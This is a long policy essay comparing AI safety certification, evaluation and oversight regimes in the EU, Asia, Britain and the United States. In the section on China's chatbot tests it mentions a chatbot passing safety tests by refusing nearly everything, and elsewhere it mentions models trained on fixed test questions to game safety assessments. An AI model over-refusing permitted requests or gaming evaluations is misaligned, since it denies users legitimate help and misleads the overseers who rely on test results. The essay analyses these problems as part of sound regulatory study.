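Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the most advanced models may pose "systemic risks" such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control, so their providers must also evaluate the models, reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

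The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Once a model reaches that figure, or the provider knows that it will, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider doesn't need permission to release the model, and no notified body has to examine it first.

Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to assess the most advanced models. A provider can go without these evaluators if it shows that its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

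The code largely leaves it to the provider to decide what counts as safe. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, takes an example from OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model. When Astra refused a dangerous request in a test of its abilities, OpenAI cautiously assumed that the model could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. Another developer could count refusals as failures, which would make its model look less dangerous on the same results. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices. The list would help officials compare companies and challenge them, but it would not set a pass mark.

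The AI Office can demand documents and information from a provider, as the European Commission's *Article 91* explains. If these don't settle whether the provider complies, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. Because the provider doesn't choose these experts, they are more like the back-checkers in Gujarat than a notified body.

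The office can then require the provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is the same as for most breaches of the high-risk rules. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and that models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

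The office gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. He had found the office very cooperative before the requests. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They could examine some of the most advanced models closely, since few companies make them, but they could hardly test every new version.

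The small company behind the CV tool does benefit from these rules, because it can complain through a channel the AI Office set up for such companies if its supplier withholds information it needs.

### Which Asian laws require certification

South Korea, Vietnam and China all have rules that apply before AI reaches users, but only Vietnam's law provides for a certificate that some systems must have first.

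| Rules | What is checked | Who checks | Does release depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The provider's documents, and sometimes the model | The AI Office, usually after release | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, if the provider seeks certification | A certifier | No |
| Vietnam's AI law | High-risk systems | A recognised body for listed systems; for others, the provider or a body it hires | Yes |
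| China's rules on generative AI | The training data and answers of services for the public | The provider, then the internet regulator | Yes, but approval is not a certificate |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as hiring, lending, healthcare and energy. Providers must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep documents showing what they did. Article 30 only tells providers of high-impact AI to "endeavour" to get certification in advance, so a company selling a CV tool to private employers could ignore it. However, public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to certified products, so a company hoping to sell to a ministry would have a commercial reason to get certified.

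Korean law handles the earlier step of classifying a system better than EU law does. A provider unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry to confirm, whereas the EU's CV-tool provider has to decide alone. The maximum fine in Korea is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before use and again after a significant change. The prime minister issues a list of high-risk systems and decides which of them need a certificate from a registered or recognised assessment body. Providers of the others may assess their own systems or hire someone to do it.

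The strictness of the Vietnamese law therefore depends on that list. If hiring tools don't need a certificate, the CV tool's provider can do its own assessment, as in the EU. A list lets the government wait until competent assessors exist before requiring a certificate for a new kind of system. Systems that were already in operation have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance.

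China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that can influence public opinion, which in practice includes chatbots open to the public. The measures exempt companies that don't offer their AI to the public, so they probably wouldn't cover a hiring tool sold only to employers, while a general chatbot needs approval before launch. By contrast, the AI Act regulates the hiring tool before it is sold but doesn't require prior approval for a general chatbot.

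China has also done what Europe's drafters have avoided and set numerical pass marks. They appear in a 2024 document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which later became the basis for a national standard:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, inspected by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
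| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test catches a chatbot that passes the others by refusing nearly everything. The samples are large enough to distinguish services with fairly similar rates of unacceptable answers. A chatbot has about a 99% chance of passing the 1,000-question test if 8% of its answers are truly unacceptable, and about a 3% chance if 12% are. But a service can pass with one unacceptable answer in ten, which would be a poor result if the questions covered doses of medicine, for example. The provider also writes its own question bank, within rules on its size and coverage, so it can prepare for the test.

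China's tests measure political conformity as well as safety. TC260's list of 31 risks includes discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also content that violates "core socialist values". The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials were putting batches of questions to companies' models, many of them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. A foreign government could borrow the method of fixed samples and pass marks, but it would have to write its own list of risks.

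By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed China's national filing. Apps built on a filed model must display the model's name and filing number, the closest thing China has to a safety mark for chatbots. The number shows that the model went through the official procedure, but it isn't a certificate, and the state doesn't vouch for the model's answers. When the internet regulator published a related register of algorithms, it warned that an entry did not amount to endorsement of the company or its product.

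### Voluntary marks

Companies can choose from several voluntary marks. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs a scheme called CertifAIEd, in which trained assessors examine an AI product for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. The IEEE also certifies people under the same name, so "CertifAIEd" in a brochure for a hiring tool could refer to the tool or to a member of the vendor's staff. Nemko, a Norwegian company long known for testing electrical goods, offers an AI Trust Mark for products that contain AI.

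Malta tried a state scheme early. Under a 2018 law, its new Digital Innovation Authority could certify "innovative technology arrangements", at first mainly blockchain software. The government's 2019 AI strategy then announced a voluntary national certification programme for AI.

Buyers do not seem to ask routinely for any of these marks. Companies that sell AI more often advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for their management systems. One likely reason is that nobody with power over the market insists on the product marks as American shops and insurers insist on the UL mark. South Korea's rule on public purchasing could create such pressure without making certification compulsory. Promoting a voluntary mark before the assessment behind it is rigorous is risky, because the companies keenest to display it may be the least trustworthy, as Edelman found with the TRUSTe seal.

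### Britain's testers and their missing powers

Britain has skilled government testers, but developers have no general duty to let them test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, evaluates the most advanced models, often before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that these evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. They also point out that the institute depends on developers' goodwill. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company.

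The AI Security Institute itself has not asked to become a certifier. Its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) stated that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want to go further. Their *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several concern things that a certification scheme would need: defined limits on acceptable risk, legal powers to get access to models, independent verification of developers' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop a release. The committee observes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether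 a model is safe.

The committee lists the definition of acceptable risk first, and this is the right order because a verifier can't pass or fail a model without that definition. Europe's draft standards let the provider decide what risk is acceptable, but the committee believes the government must decide, and be accountable to Parliament. The decision will be hard because experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are, as Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs.

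The committee also singles out releases that nobody can reverse, such as models that anyone may download. Because these models cannot be recalled as unsafe toys can, they have to be checked before release. A British rule would also be weakest for these models. As the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and a British ban would not stop a company in Hangzhou from putting a model online.

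The government had already sought some of these powers in October, when it proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and require them to run tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it. She also fears that developers will keep their models out of Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

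Those figures are a reason for caution, but weak evidence against testing powers in particular. Britain had no law on the safety of advanced models when the delays occurred, so companies must have had other reasons, such as data protection or commercial timing. An inspection power also need not delay a release if officials use it afterwards, as the AI Office can. Requiring companies to show evidence before release would be more likely to cause delay.

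On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI: human control, transparency, benefit to the public and independent verification of how developers manage risks. He suggested that the verifiers might work inside AI companies, according to the transcript published by the committee member Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and did not announce a certification law.

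Embedded experts would see far more than a notified body that visits once a year. They could watch a model during training, and would notice if the company sold a different version from the one it had tested, as PIP did with its implants. But they would depend on the company for desks and access, and perhaps for permission to publish. Byrne raised this problem with the prime minister, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an evaluator published about its safety work. A company may have good reasons to remove details, such as security, but readers can't judge those reasons unless someone independent has seen the full text.

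MPs and peers have also called for chatbots to go through tests like those for physical products before they reach the public. Peers proposed a kitemark for AI as early as 2022, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for responsibility for harm to fall on those best able to prevent it. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers set safety requirements for goods, but it defines a product as a "tangible item", so it covers a talking toy rabbit but not the same chatbot on a website. Ministers therefore couldn't introduce the chatbot tests by regulation alone, and Parliament would have to widen the definition or pass a separate law.

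Widening the definition of a product to include software would be easier than designing a test for every kind of AI system. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already treats software as a product and sets requirements that an assessor can check. No one has yet devised an adequate test for a chatbot that talks to lonely teenagers. An assessor could run thousands of simulated conversations about self-harm and count the dangerous replies, but harm may also build up over months of conversation in which no single reply looks dangerous.

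### Auditors and evaluators in the United States

In 2025, California passed the first American state law aimed at the most advanced AI models. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. They must disclose in the report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

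The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

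The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards. An auditor can learn how a company works in the meantime, but any early verdict will rest on criteria that the company and the auditor agreed between themselves. Each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false passes in Gujarat. An audit of internal controls need not include any test of the model. The accord is also voluntary, so a release doesn't depend on the audit.

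A binding law would have to define who may evaluate AI models. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would need no licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

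Anthropic's draft rule on blocking a model puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a safety mark puts it on the manufacturer. The stroke software's maker has to satisfy a notified body before selling it, so the product stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. Under Anthropic's draft, a model would stay on sale in that case. Evidence about AI will often be inconclusive, so whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose. After 3,000 trials without a dangerous failure, for example, a developer can't show that such failures are rarer than about 1 in 1,000, and the government can't show that they occur at all.

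One argument for the draft's rule is that a government able to block models on suspicion might use that power against a company it disliked. Another is that needlessly delaying a model that helps doctors or programmers also harms people. A court is a reasonable safeguard against abuse of the power. But Congress could keep the court and still require less than proof of an imminent catastrophe, for example by letting a judge suspend a release for 60 days while evaluators investigate a specific warning sign.

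Licensing evaluators raises a similar trade-off. Without it, a developer could hire a friendly consultancy with no testing experience and truthfully announce that an outside evaluator had examined its model. Europe uses accreditation and notification to keep such firms out of compulsory assessments. But few organisations can test advanced models well, and some of the best are small research groups that might struggle with a long application. Licensing also gives a government agency power over evaluators, which might then hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the government.

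Congress could reduce these problems by licensing evaluators for particular tests. A group of five biologists might qualify to check whether a model helps people make pathogens, without having to show that it could also assess cyberattacks. The EU does something like this when it approves notified bodies only for certain kinds of AI. The agency would still need to find out whether licensed evaluators were competent. It could give several of them the same model with a planted flaw and see which ones found it.

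## Why regulators and governments have objected to AI safety marks

American lawmakers have yet to settle who may evaluate AI models. In 2022, British ministers rejected a proposal to certify AI tools used by the police and the courts. Most of their reasons would also apply to a mark for any AI system.

### The police kitemark

The Justice and Home Affairs Committee of Britain's House of Lords spent ten months studying how police forces use facial recognition, crime prediction and similar tools. Each of the 43 forces in England and Wales could buy whatever tools it liked. In March 2022 the committee proposed a national body that would set scientific standards and certify tools against them. It compared the certificate to the Kitemark, a voluntary quality mark that BSI awards to many ordinary products, but the police certificate would have been compulsory. According to techUK's *House of Lords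 Report questions technology’s role in the justice system*, forces would not have been allowed to introduce uncertified tools but could have chosen freely among certified ones.

The Conservative government refused. Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations* reports its reply that certification could work in some contexts but could "also create false confidence and be prohibitively costly". Hansard's *Technology Rules* (2022) records further objections from Lord Sharpe, a junior Home Office minister, when peers debated the refusal in November 2022. He said that a compulsory standard the sector had not agreed on might be easy to game, and that the police might treat a certificate as a substitute for their own judgement. He also said that whether a force may use a tool depends on the particular case, so no certificate can settle it in advance.

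### False confidence

A mark creates false confidence when people trust a product more than the test behind the mark justifies. The website trust seals had that effect, so the government's worry was reasonable. But a fair assessment would compare what police officers believe about a product when it has a mark with what they believe when there is no mark.

Buyers were already confident in these tools because they trusted the people selling them. Baroness Hamwee, who chaired the committee, said that an officer buying a product could be vulnerable to an overenthusiastic sales pitch. Baroness Sanderson, from the minister's own party, quoted a developer who had watched salespeople "shout a number that they do not understand". The security company NCC Group had told the committee that sellers often made claims about machine-learning products that no independent third party had verified.

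Later in the debate, Lord Sharpe himself relied on an outside test to reassure peers about racial bias. He said the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had found almost no detectable bias in the facial-recognition algorithm that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police used. If an independent test can justify confidence in that algorithm, a scheme that requires such tests for all algorithms could do the same for others.

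The American result also did not cover other algorithms. In November 2025 a Home Office report on the algorithm that searches the police national database found false positive rates of up to 9.9% for black women. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), cited that figure to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. A good result for one algorithm is no evidence about another, which is a reason to test each one before use.

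False confidence is therefore a decisive objection to a lenient or vague mark. A strict mark would still create some false confidence, because people read more into a symbol than the test supports, as they can with the CE mark on a toy. A police certificate could reduce the problem by listing the measured error rates for each group instead of showing only a pass.

### Tests that are easy to game

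Lord Sharpe's point about gaming is stronger than the peers acknowledged. If a committee has to write a test before anyone knows what makes a tool good, the test will probably measure whatever is easy to measure, and sellers will learn to do well on that.

Safety tests for AI are easier to game than those for most products. A developer can train a model on a fixed set of test questions and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged, whereas a toy maker can pass a 70-newton seam test only by sewing a strong seam, which makes the toy safer. Assessors can prevent this by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often, but that makes every assessment more expensive.

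The minister's argument was about timing, because the government had accepted compulsory standards for a related technology. He told peers that it had established a statutory code for digital forensics and given the forensic regulator a legal basis. He said the government would keep learning as practitioners settled on particular standards.

Baroness Primarolo, another member of the committee, argued against waiting because the 43 forces were evaluating tools mostly in isolation, if at all, and the public could not examine the results. Common practice develops slowly when forces cannot see each other's findings. She pointed to NICE, the body that judges which drugs work well enough for the health service, and asked why the justice system could not have an equivalent.

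Europe's experience since then supports the minister's view on whether legislation or standards should come first. The EU legislated first, and in late 2026 its standards for accuracy and bias are still unfinished. This is an argument against making a mark compulsory before a usable test exists, and it would no longer apply once there was such a test.

### Hiding behind the certificate

Lord Sharpe said, "Organisations should not hide behind regulations or certification." If a police force's facial-recognition system led to a wrongful arrest, the chief constable could point to the system's certificate, and the certifier could say it had tested only what the standard required.

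Baroness Hamwee shared this worry. In her closing speech she mentioned thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. She concluded that the tests have to be right, because otherwise a company will use compliance with them as its defence. The minister saw the same risk as an argument against certificates.

Lawmakers can remove much of the danger of a safety mark by not letting companies use it as a legal defence. Neither the Cyber Trust Mark nor the CE mark shields a company from being sued.

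To challenge evidence from an AI system, a defendant in a criminal trial would need the system's test results and someone to explain them, and a safety mark provides neither. Lord Hope, a retired judge, told the debate about a man whom a jury had convicted on the evidence of a primitive facial-recognition system. Lord Hope's court set the conviction aside because problems with legal aid had left the man without an expert to challenge that evidence. A second jury heard expert evidence and convicted him again. If the system had come with an official certificate, a court might have been less willing to hear the challenge.

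### Who would bear the cost

Baroness Sanderson accepted that the committee's proposals would cost money. The committee answered with the slogan "evaluate centrally, procure locally", which Baroness Ludford quoted to the minister.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a thorough assessment for a central certificate costs £200,000 for one facial-recognition tool. If all 43 police forces use the tool, that is about £4,650 each. If each force instead ran its own superficial check for £20,000, they would spend £860,000 in total and learn less.

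When only one force wants a tool, a single sale has to cover the whole £200,000, which may exceed the price of the product, so the seller gives up. A compulsory certificate therefore favours tools with many buyers, whatever their quality. The same happens with medical devices and toys, although a pull test on a toy's seam costs far less than a study of how an algorithm performs on different groups of people. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by charging small sellers less or by exempting tools that can do little harm.

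### What a mark on a tool can't settle

The objection about individual cases is the hardest to answer because it is correct. If a facial-recognition camera wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 people who are not on the watch list, and 50,000 people walk past it in a day, officers will get about 50 false alerts. Stopping 50 innocent people may be justified in the search for a kidnapped child but is much harder to justify in the search for a shoplifter, even though the tool and its error rate are the same.

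Baroness Hamwee had addressed this point before the minister spoke. She said that even with a certificate, the police would still have to assess whether each deployment was necessary and proportionate. Baroness Sanderson repeated a conference speaker's analogy that a car needs a roadworthiness test and its driver also needs a licence, neither of which had an equivalent for police AI at the time.

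Stephenson's evidence in 2026 shows why a tool's performance and the lawfulness of its use have to be kept separate. She pointed out that London's police had used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger minority-ethnic populations. People decided where to use it, and an algorithm with equal error rates for every group would not have changed that decision. No mark on a product can certify such decisions, so a mark should not claim to show that a use is lawful, though it could still report how well the tool works.

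### Whether AI is too varied for one regime

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reopened the argument in July 2025 with an inquiry into AI. On 4 February 2026 it questioned three regulators: Ofcom, which oversees communications and online safety; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law; and the EHRC. Members asked them about a dedicated AI regulator and about powers to approve products before release. They did not ask about a safety mark, so the answers are only indirectly relevant to one.

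Baroness Chakrabarti, who had argued for the police kitemark in 2022, compared AI with medicines. She said both are big businesses that can do enormous good and a lot of damage, and that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied that the comparison was central. Governments would normally leave a technology like electricity to the regulators of the sectors it affects most, he said, but AI may need something more specific if it is more like pharmaceuticals. He said this was still being debated and did not take a side. Stephenson said that AI "is not one thing", because the term covers narrow tools such as live facial recognition as well as general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. Neither Breeze nor Stephenson rejected a new regulator outright.

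The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was firmer when he appeared three weeks later. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI is a general-purpose way of analysing data, much more like the internet than like medicine (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In his view, existing laws apply to AI as they do to any other statistical method, and regulators mostly check compliance after release. He was defending a Labour government's policy, but his position was close to that of the Conservatives, whose *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* had also favoured regulating AI according to its context.

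In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights responded with a scheme of risk levels, summarised in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Few duties would apply to low-risk systems, systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need prior approval, and Parliament would ban some uses. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026) lists planning social events and shopping among the committee's examples of low risk. The committee did not propose a mark, but prior approval is stricter than the CE mark in one respect, because an authority has to give permission.

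Product law also undermines the claim that AI systems are too varied for a common scheme. Stuffed rabbits, circular saws and artificial hips all carry the CE mark, though each has its own requirements and assessment procedure. Variety is a reason not to use one test for everything, but nobody has seriously proposed that.

A better version of the argument concerns variety within a single product. A hip implant has one use, but a chatbot may draft a letter, explain a blood test and rank job applicants in the same afternoon. Sorting products into sectors doesn't help when one product belongs to several. Regulators partly solve this problem in medicine by approving a drug for stated conditions and letting doctors prescribe it for others on their own responsibility. The AI Act's rule on intended purpose works in a similar way. But a doctor who departs from the approved use has years of training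 and a professional body to answer to, while an office manager who asks a chatbot to rank CVs usually has neither.

### Whether AI changes too fast

All three regulators named the pace of change as a difficulty. Breeze considered it the biggest, even though Ofcom employed about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Stephenson gave the example of live facial recognition, which the police first used in 2016. Ten years later, the government was only just considering how to regulate it.

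Her example can support either side. It shows that lawmakers are slow, so a detailed rule may be out of date when it arrives. It also shows that when they wait for a technology to settle, people live with it for a decade under rules written for something else. Breeze described a similar gap in the online-safety law, which did not squarely cover new AI chatbots and image generators because Parliament had written it around particular types of service, such as search engines and platforms where users share content.

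The committee's remedy is to put broad principles in an Act of Parliament and the details in codes of practice, which officials can update more quickly. EU product law is similarly divided between legislation and standards, but British codes would need to be published much faster than European standards are.

Flexible codes also don't solve the problem that a product can change faster than it can be assessed. Suppose the provider of a CV tool releases an update every four weeks and an outside assessment takes six. If every update needed a new assessment, the certificate would always describe an older version than the one on sale. If only two of the year's 13 updates were important enough to need one, assessments would take up 12 weeks and the certificate would be valid for most of the year. The outcome depends heavily on which updates lawmakers count as substantial modifications. Advance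 approval of planned changes, as American regulators allow for medical devices, would reduce the delay further. So would the staged rollout that MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) describes.

Rapid change is therefore a good objection to a one-time certificate that is never reviewed. The objection has little to do with toys, but it applies almost as strongly to other software, and the Cyber Resilience Act still extends the CE mark to that software.

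### Whether sector regulators are enough

A general AI authority would have to learn what existing regulators already know about their sectors, such as what a missed stroke does to a patient or how banks lend. Breeze said that Ofcom would want any co-ordinating body to delegate matters in which Ofcom had the expertise. Stephenson wanted the government to fund the existing regulators properly first, so that they could work together. Both were defending their own institutions, but Stephenson had figures to support her case. The EHRC's budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, apart from a small rise due in the coming year, and she put the loss over ten years at 35%.

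But many important uses of AI have no sector regulator. Computer Weekly reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, listed employment, recruitment, and much of benefits and tax administration. Stephenson gave the example of the tax authority's attempt to identify people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases it identified, they had not permanently left. Some might have come home across the land border between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, where the data did not record their return.

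Dame Chi Onwurah, an MP attending the session as a guest, asked Narayan whether the government had finished the analysis of regulatory gaps that another committee had requested in 2023. He replied that he had not seen a single analysis covering AI as a whole. His department had looked at online safety, found a gap concerning chatbots and sought powers to close it, but he could not speak for regulators outside the department.

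Another weakness of checking after release is that somebody has to discover the harm and be able to act on it. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the company's facial-recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. He could not have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support. A rejected job applicant is worse off than the driver, who at least knew that the software had failed.

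Baroness Chakrabarti asked the three regulators whether any of them could give or refuse prior approval for a new AI product. The EHRC could not. William Malcolm of the ICO said organisations must consult his office about high-risk uses of personal data, but that it had no veto. In its report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and recommended a single independent oversight body.

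The sector argument concerns who should be in charge of regulating AI. It doesn't settle whether AI should need a mark, because sector regulators could run one. In both Britain and the EU, AI that counts as a medical device already needs a mark under medical-device law, and health authorities supervise the bodies that assess it. The argument also leaves open who should be in charge of hiring tools in Britain, where no sector regulator covers them.

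The government has not replied to the committee, although its response was due on 14 November 2026. The Open Rights Group complained about the missing response in its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December. Narayan (2026) wrote to a different committee in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This is vaguer than the 2022 refusal and leaves open the possibility of certification.

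### Regulators who wanted a stricter mark

In a June 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act, the EU's data-protection authorities objected that the proposed safety mark would be too weak. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.

The authorities objected first to self-assessment. The draft let providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, and the authorities wanted an outside body to do it as a general rule. They acknowledged that data-protection law doesn't require this even for risky uses of personal data, but they wanted to go further because nobody yet fully understood the risks of AI. The best reply, which lawmakers gave in the final Act, is that too few outsiders were competent to do the work. Both sides argued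 from a lack of knowledge, which the authorities took as a reason to require outside assessment and the lawmakers as a reason to expect little from it yet.

The authorities also complained that the draft did not connect the CE mark clearly to data-protection law. A provider might train a CV tool on millions of CVs that it had no right to use, meet every requirement in the draft and put the mark on the tool. An employer would then buy a product that carried an official-looking mark even though its development had broken the law. They wanted compliance with data-protection law to be a condition of the mark.

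Lawmakers went part of the way by requiring providers of high-risk systems that process personal data to state in their declaration of conformity that the system complies with data-protection law. For most listed uses, no outsider now checks that statement before sale. The provider can't fully guarantee compliance either, because compliance also depends on the employer, who may keep rejected applicants' CVs for ten years or give the tool information the employer has no right to hold. A mark could reasonably cover how the provider obtained its training data, but not how a customer will later use the tool, for the same reason that a police kitemark couldn't show whether a particular search was proportionate.

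The authorities had an interest here too, because in the same opinion they asked lawmakers to make data-protection authorities the national supervisors of the AI Act, which would have enlarged their role. But they were among the few regulators who had enforced a law that relies on companies to assess their own risks, and even with that experience they did not trust self-assessment for AI.

### Britain's roadmap for AI assurance

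The British government considered certification again in September 2025, in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. The government wanted the private market for assurance to grow, and was concerned that buyers couldn't tell good assurers from bad ones.

The government considered three remedies: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It favoured starting with the professionals, because the other two options depend on settled technical standards, which AI mostly lacked. The government therefore planned to bring together a group of organisations to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support a professional certificate. It also announced an £11 million fund for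 new assurance techniques.

The roadmap identified a difficulty with certificates for AI systems, which was that nobody could yet show who was competent to award them. It did not propose a mark, nor did it repeat the argument that certificates are misleading in themselves. It shared Lord Sharpe's point about consensus but not his conclusion, since it included a plan for creating what was missing.

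Certifying people first makes sense while methods are changing, because a well-trained assessor can adopt a better test as soon as one appears. But it doesn't ensure that any tool gets tested, since a CV tool's provider doesn't have to hire a certified professional. Even a highly ethical professional may have only a poor test to use.

Britain's commercial ambition for AI certification has outlasted the objections. In 2022 Baroness Chakrabarti told peers that Britain could become a world leader in kitemarking AI, and that other countries might adopt its system much as companies choose English law for their contracts. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that Britain could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance. Foreign buyers would have more reason to trust British assurers if Britain relied on them at home.

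### The American dispute over assurance laboratories

In the United States, the sharpest criticism has been about who runs the tests. The Coalition for Health AI, a private group whose founders and early members include the Mayo Clinic, Duke University, Microsoft and Google, promoted a national network of "assurance laboratories" to evaluate medical AI. A laboratory at a large hospital could test a developer's product on the hospital's own patient records and report how well it worked for different groups of patients. Many of these products, such as software for managing hospital appointments, never go through a federal safety review.

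Two federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Micky Tripathi, then the government's health-technology coordinator, co-wrote the article in the medical journal *JAMA* that proposed the network. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, said he knew of no American health system able to validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Small rural hospitals would be even less able to do this alone than the largest ones.

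Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that some laboratories would belong to institutions that developed AI or had close ties to companies that did, and would be judging their competitors. After the change of administration, political leaders at the Department of Health and Human Services took up the criticism. In October 2025 the deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, said that the coalition did not speak for the government, and objected to large established companies setting rules that could shut out start-ups. FDA specialists had helped to write the proposal that these political appointees were attacking.

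The coalition replied that its membership had grown to include many start-ups and patient groups, that taking part was voluntary, and that its draft rules required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Disclosure is a weak safeguard, because a start-up that learns its assessor has a financial interest in a rival product still has no way to get a fairer test.

America's older testing laboratories avoid this conflict. UL tests toasters but doesn't make them, so it gains nothing when a new toaster company fails. A hospital that sells its own diagnostic software could gain if a competitor's product failed the hospital's tests. The remedy is to bar laboratories from assessing products that compete with their own or their backers', or to have a public authority assign the work, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

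These changes would not resolve the complaint about start-ups, because testing costs burden small companies most under any compulsory mark, including those on ordinary products. Fees that rise with turnover would help, as would a publicly funded laboratory. Without any laboratories, start-ups save the fee, but a rural hospital that can't test software itself has to rely on the seller's claims, as the British police forces did in 2022.
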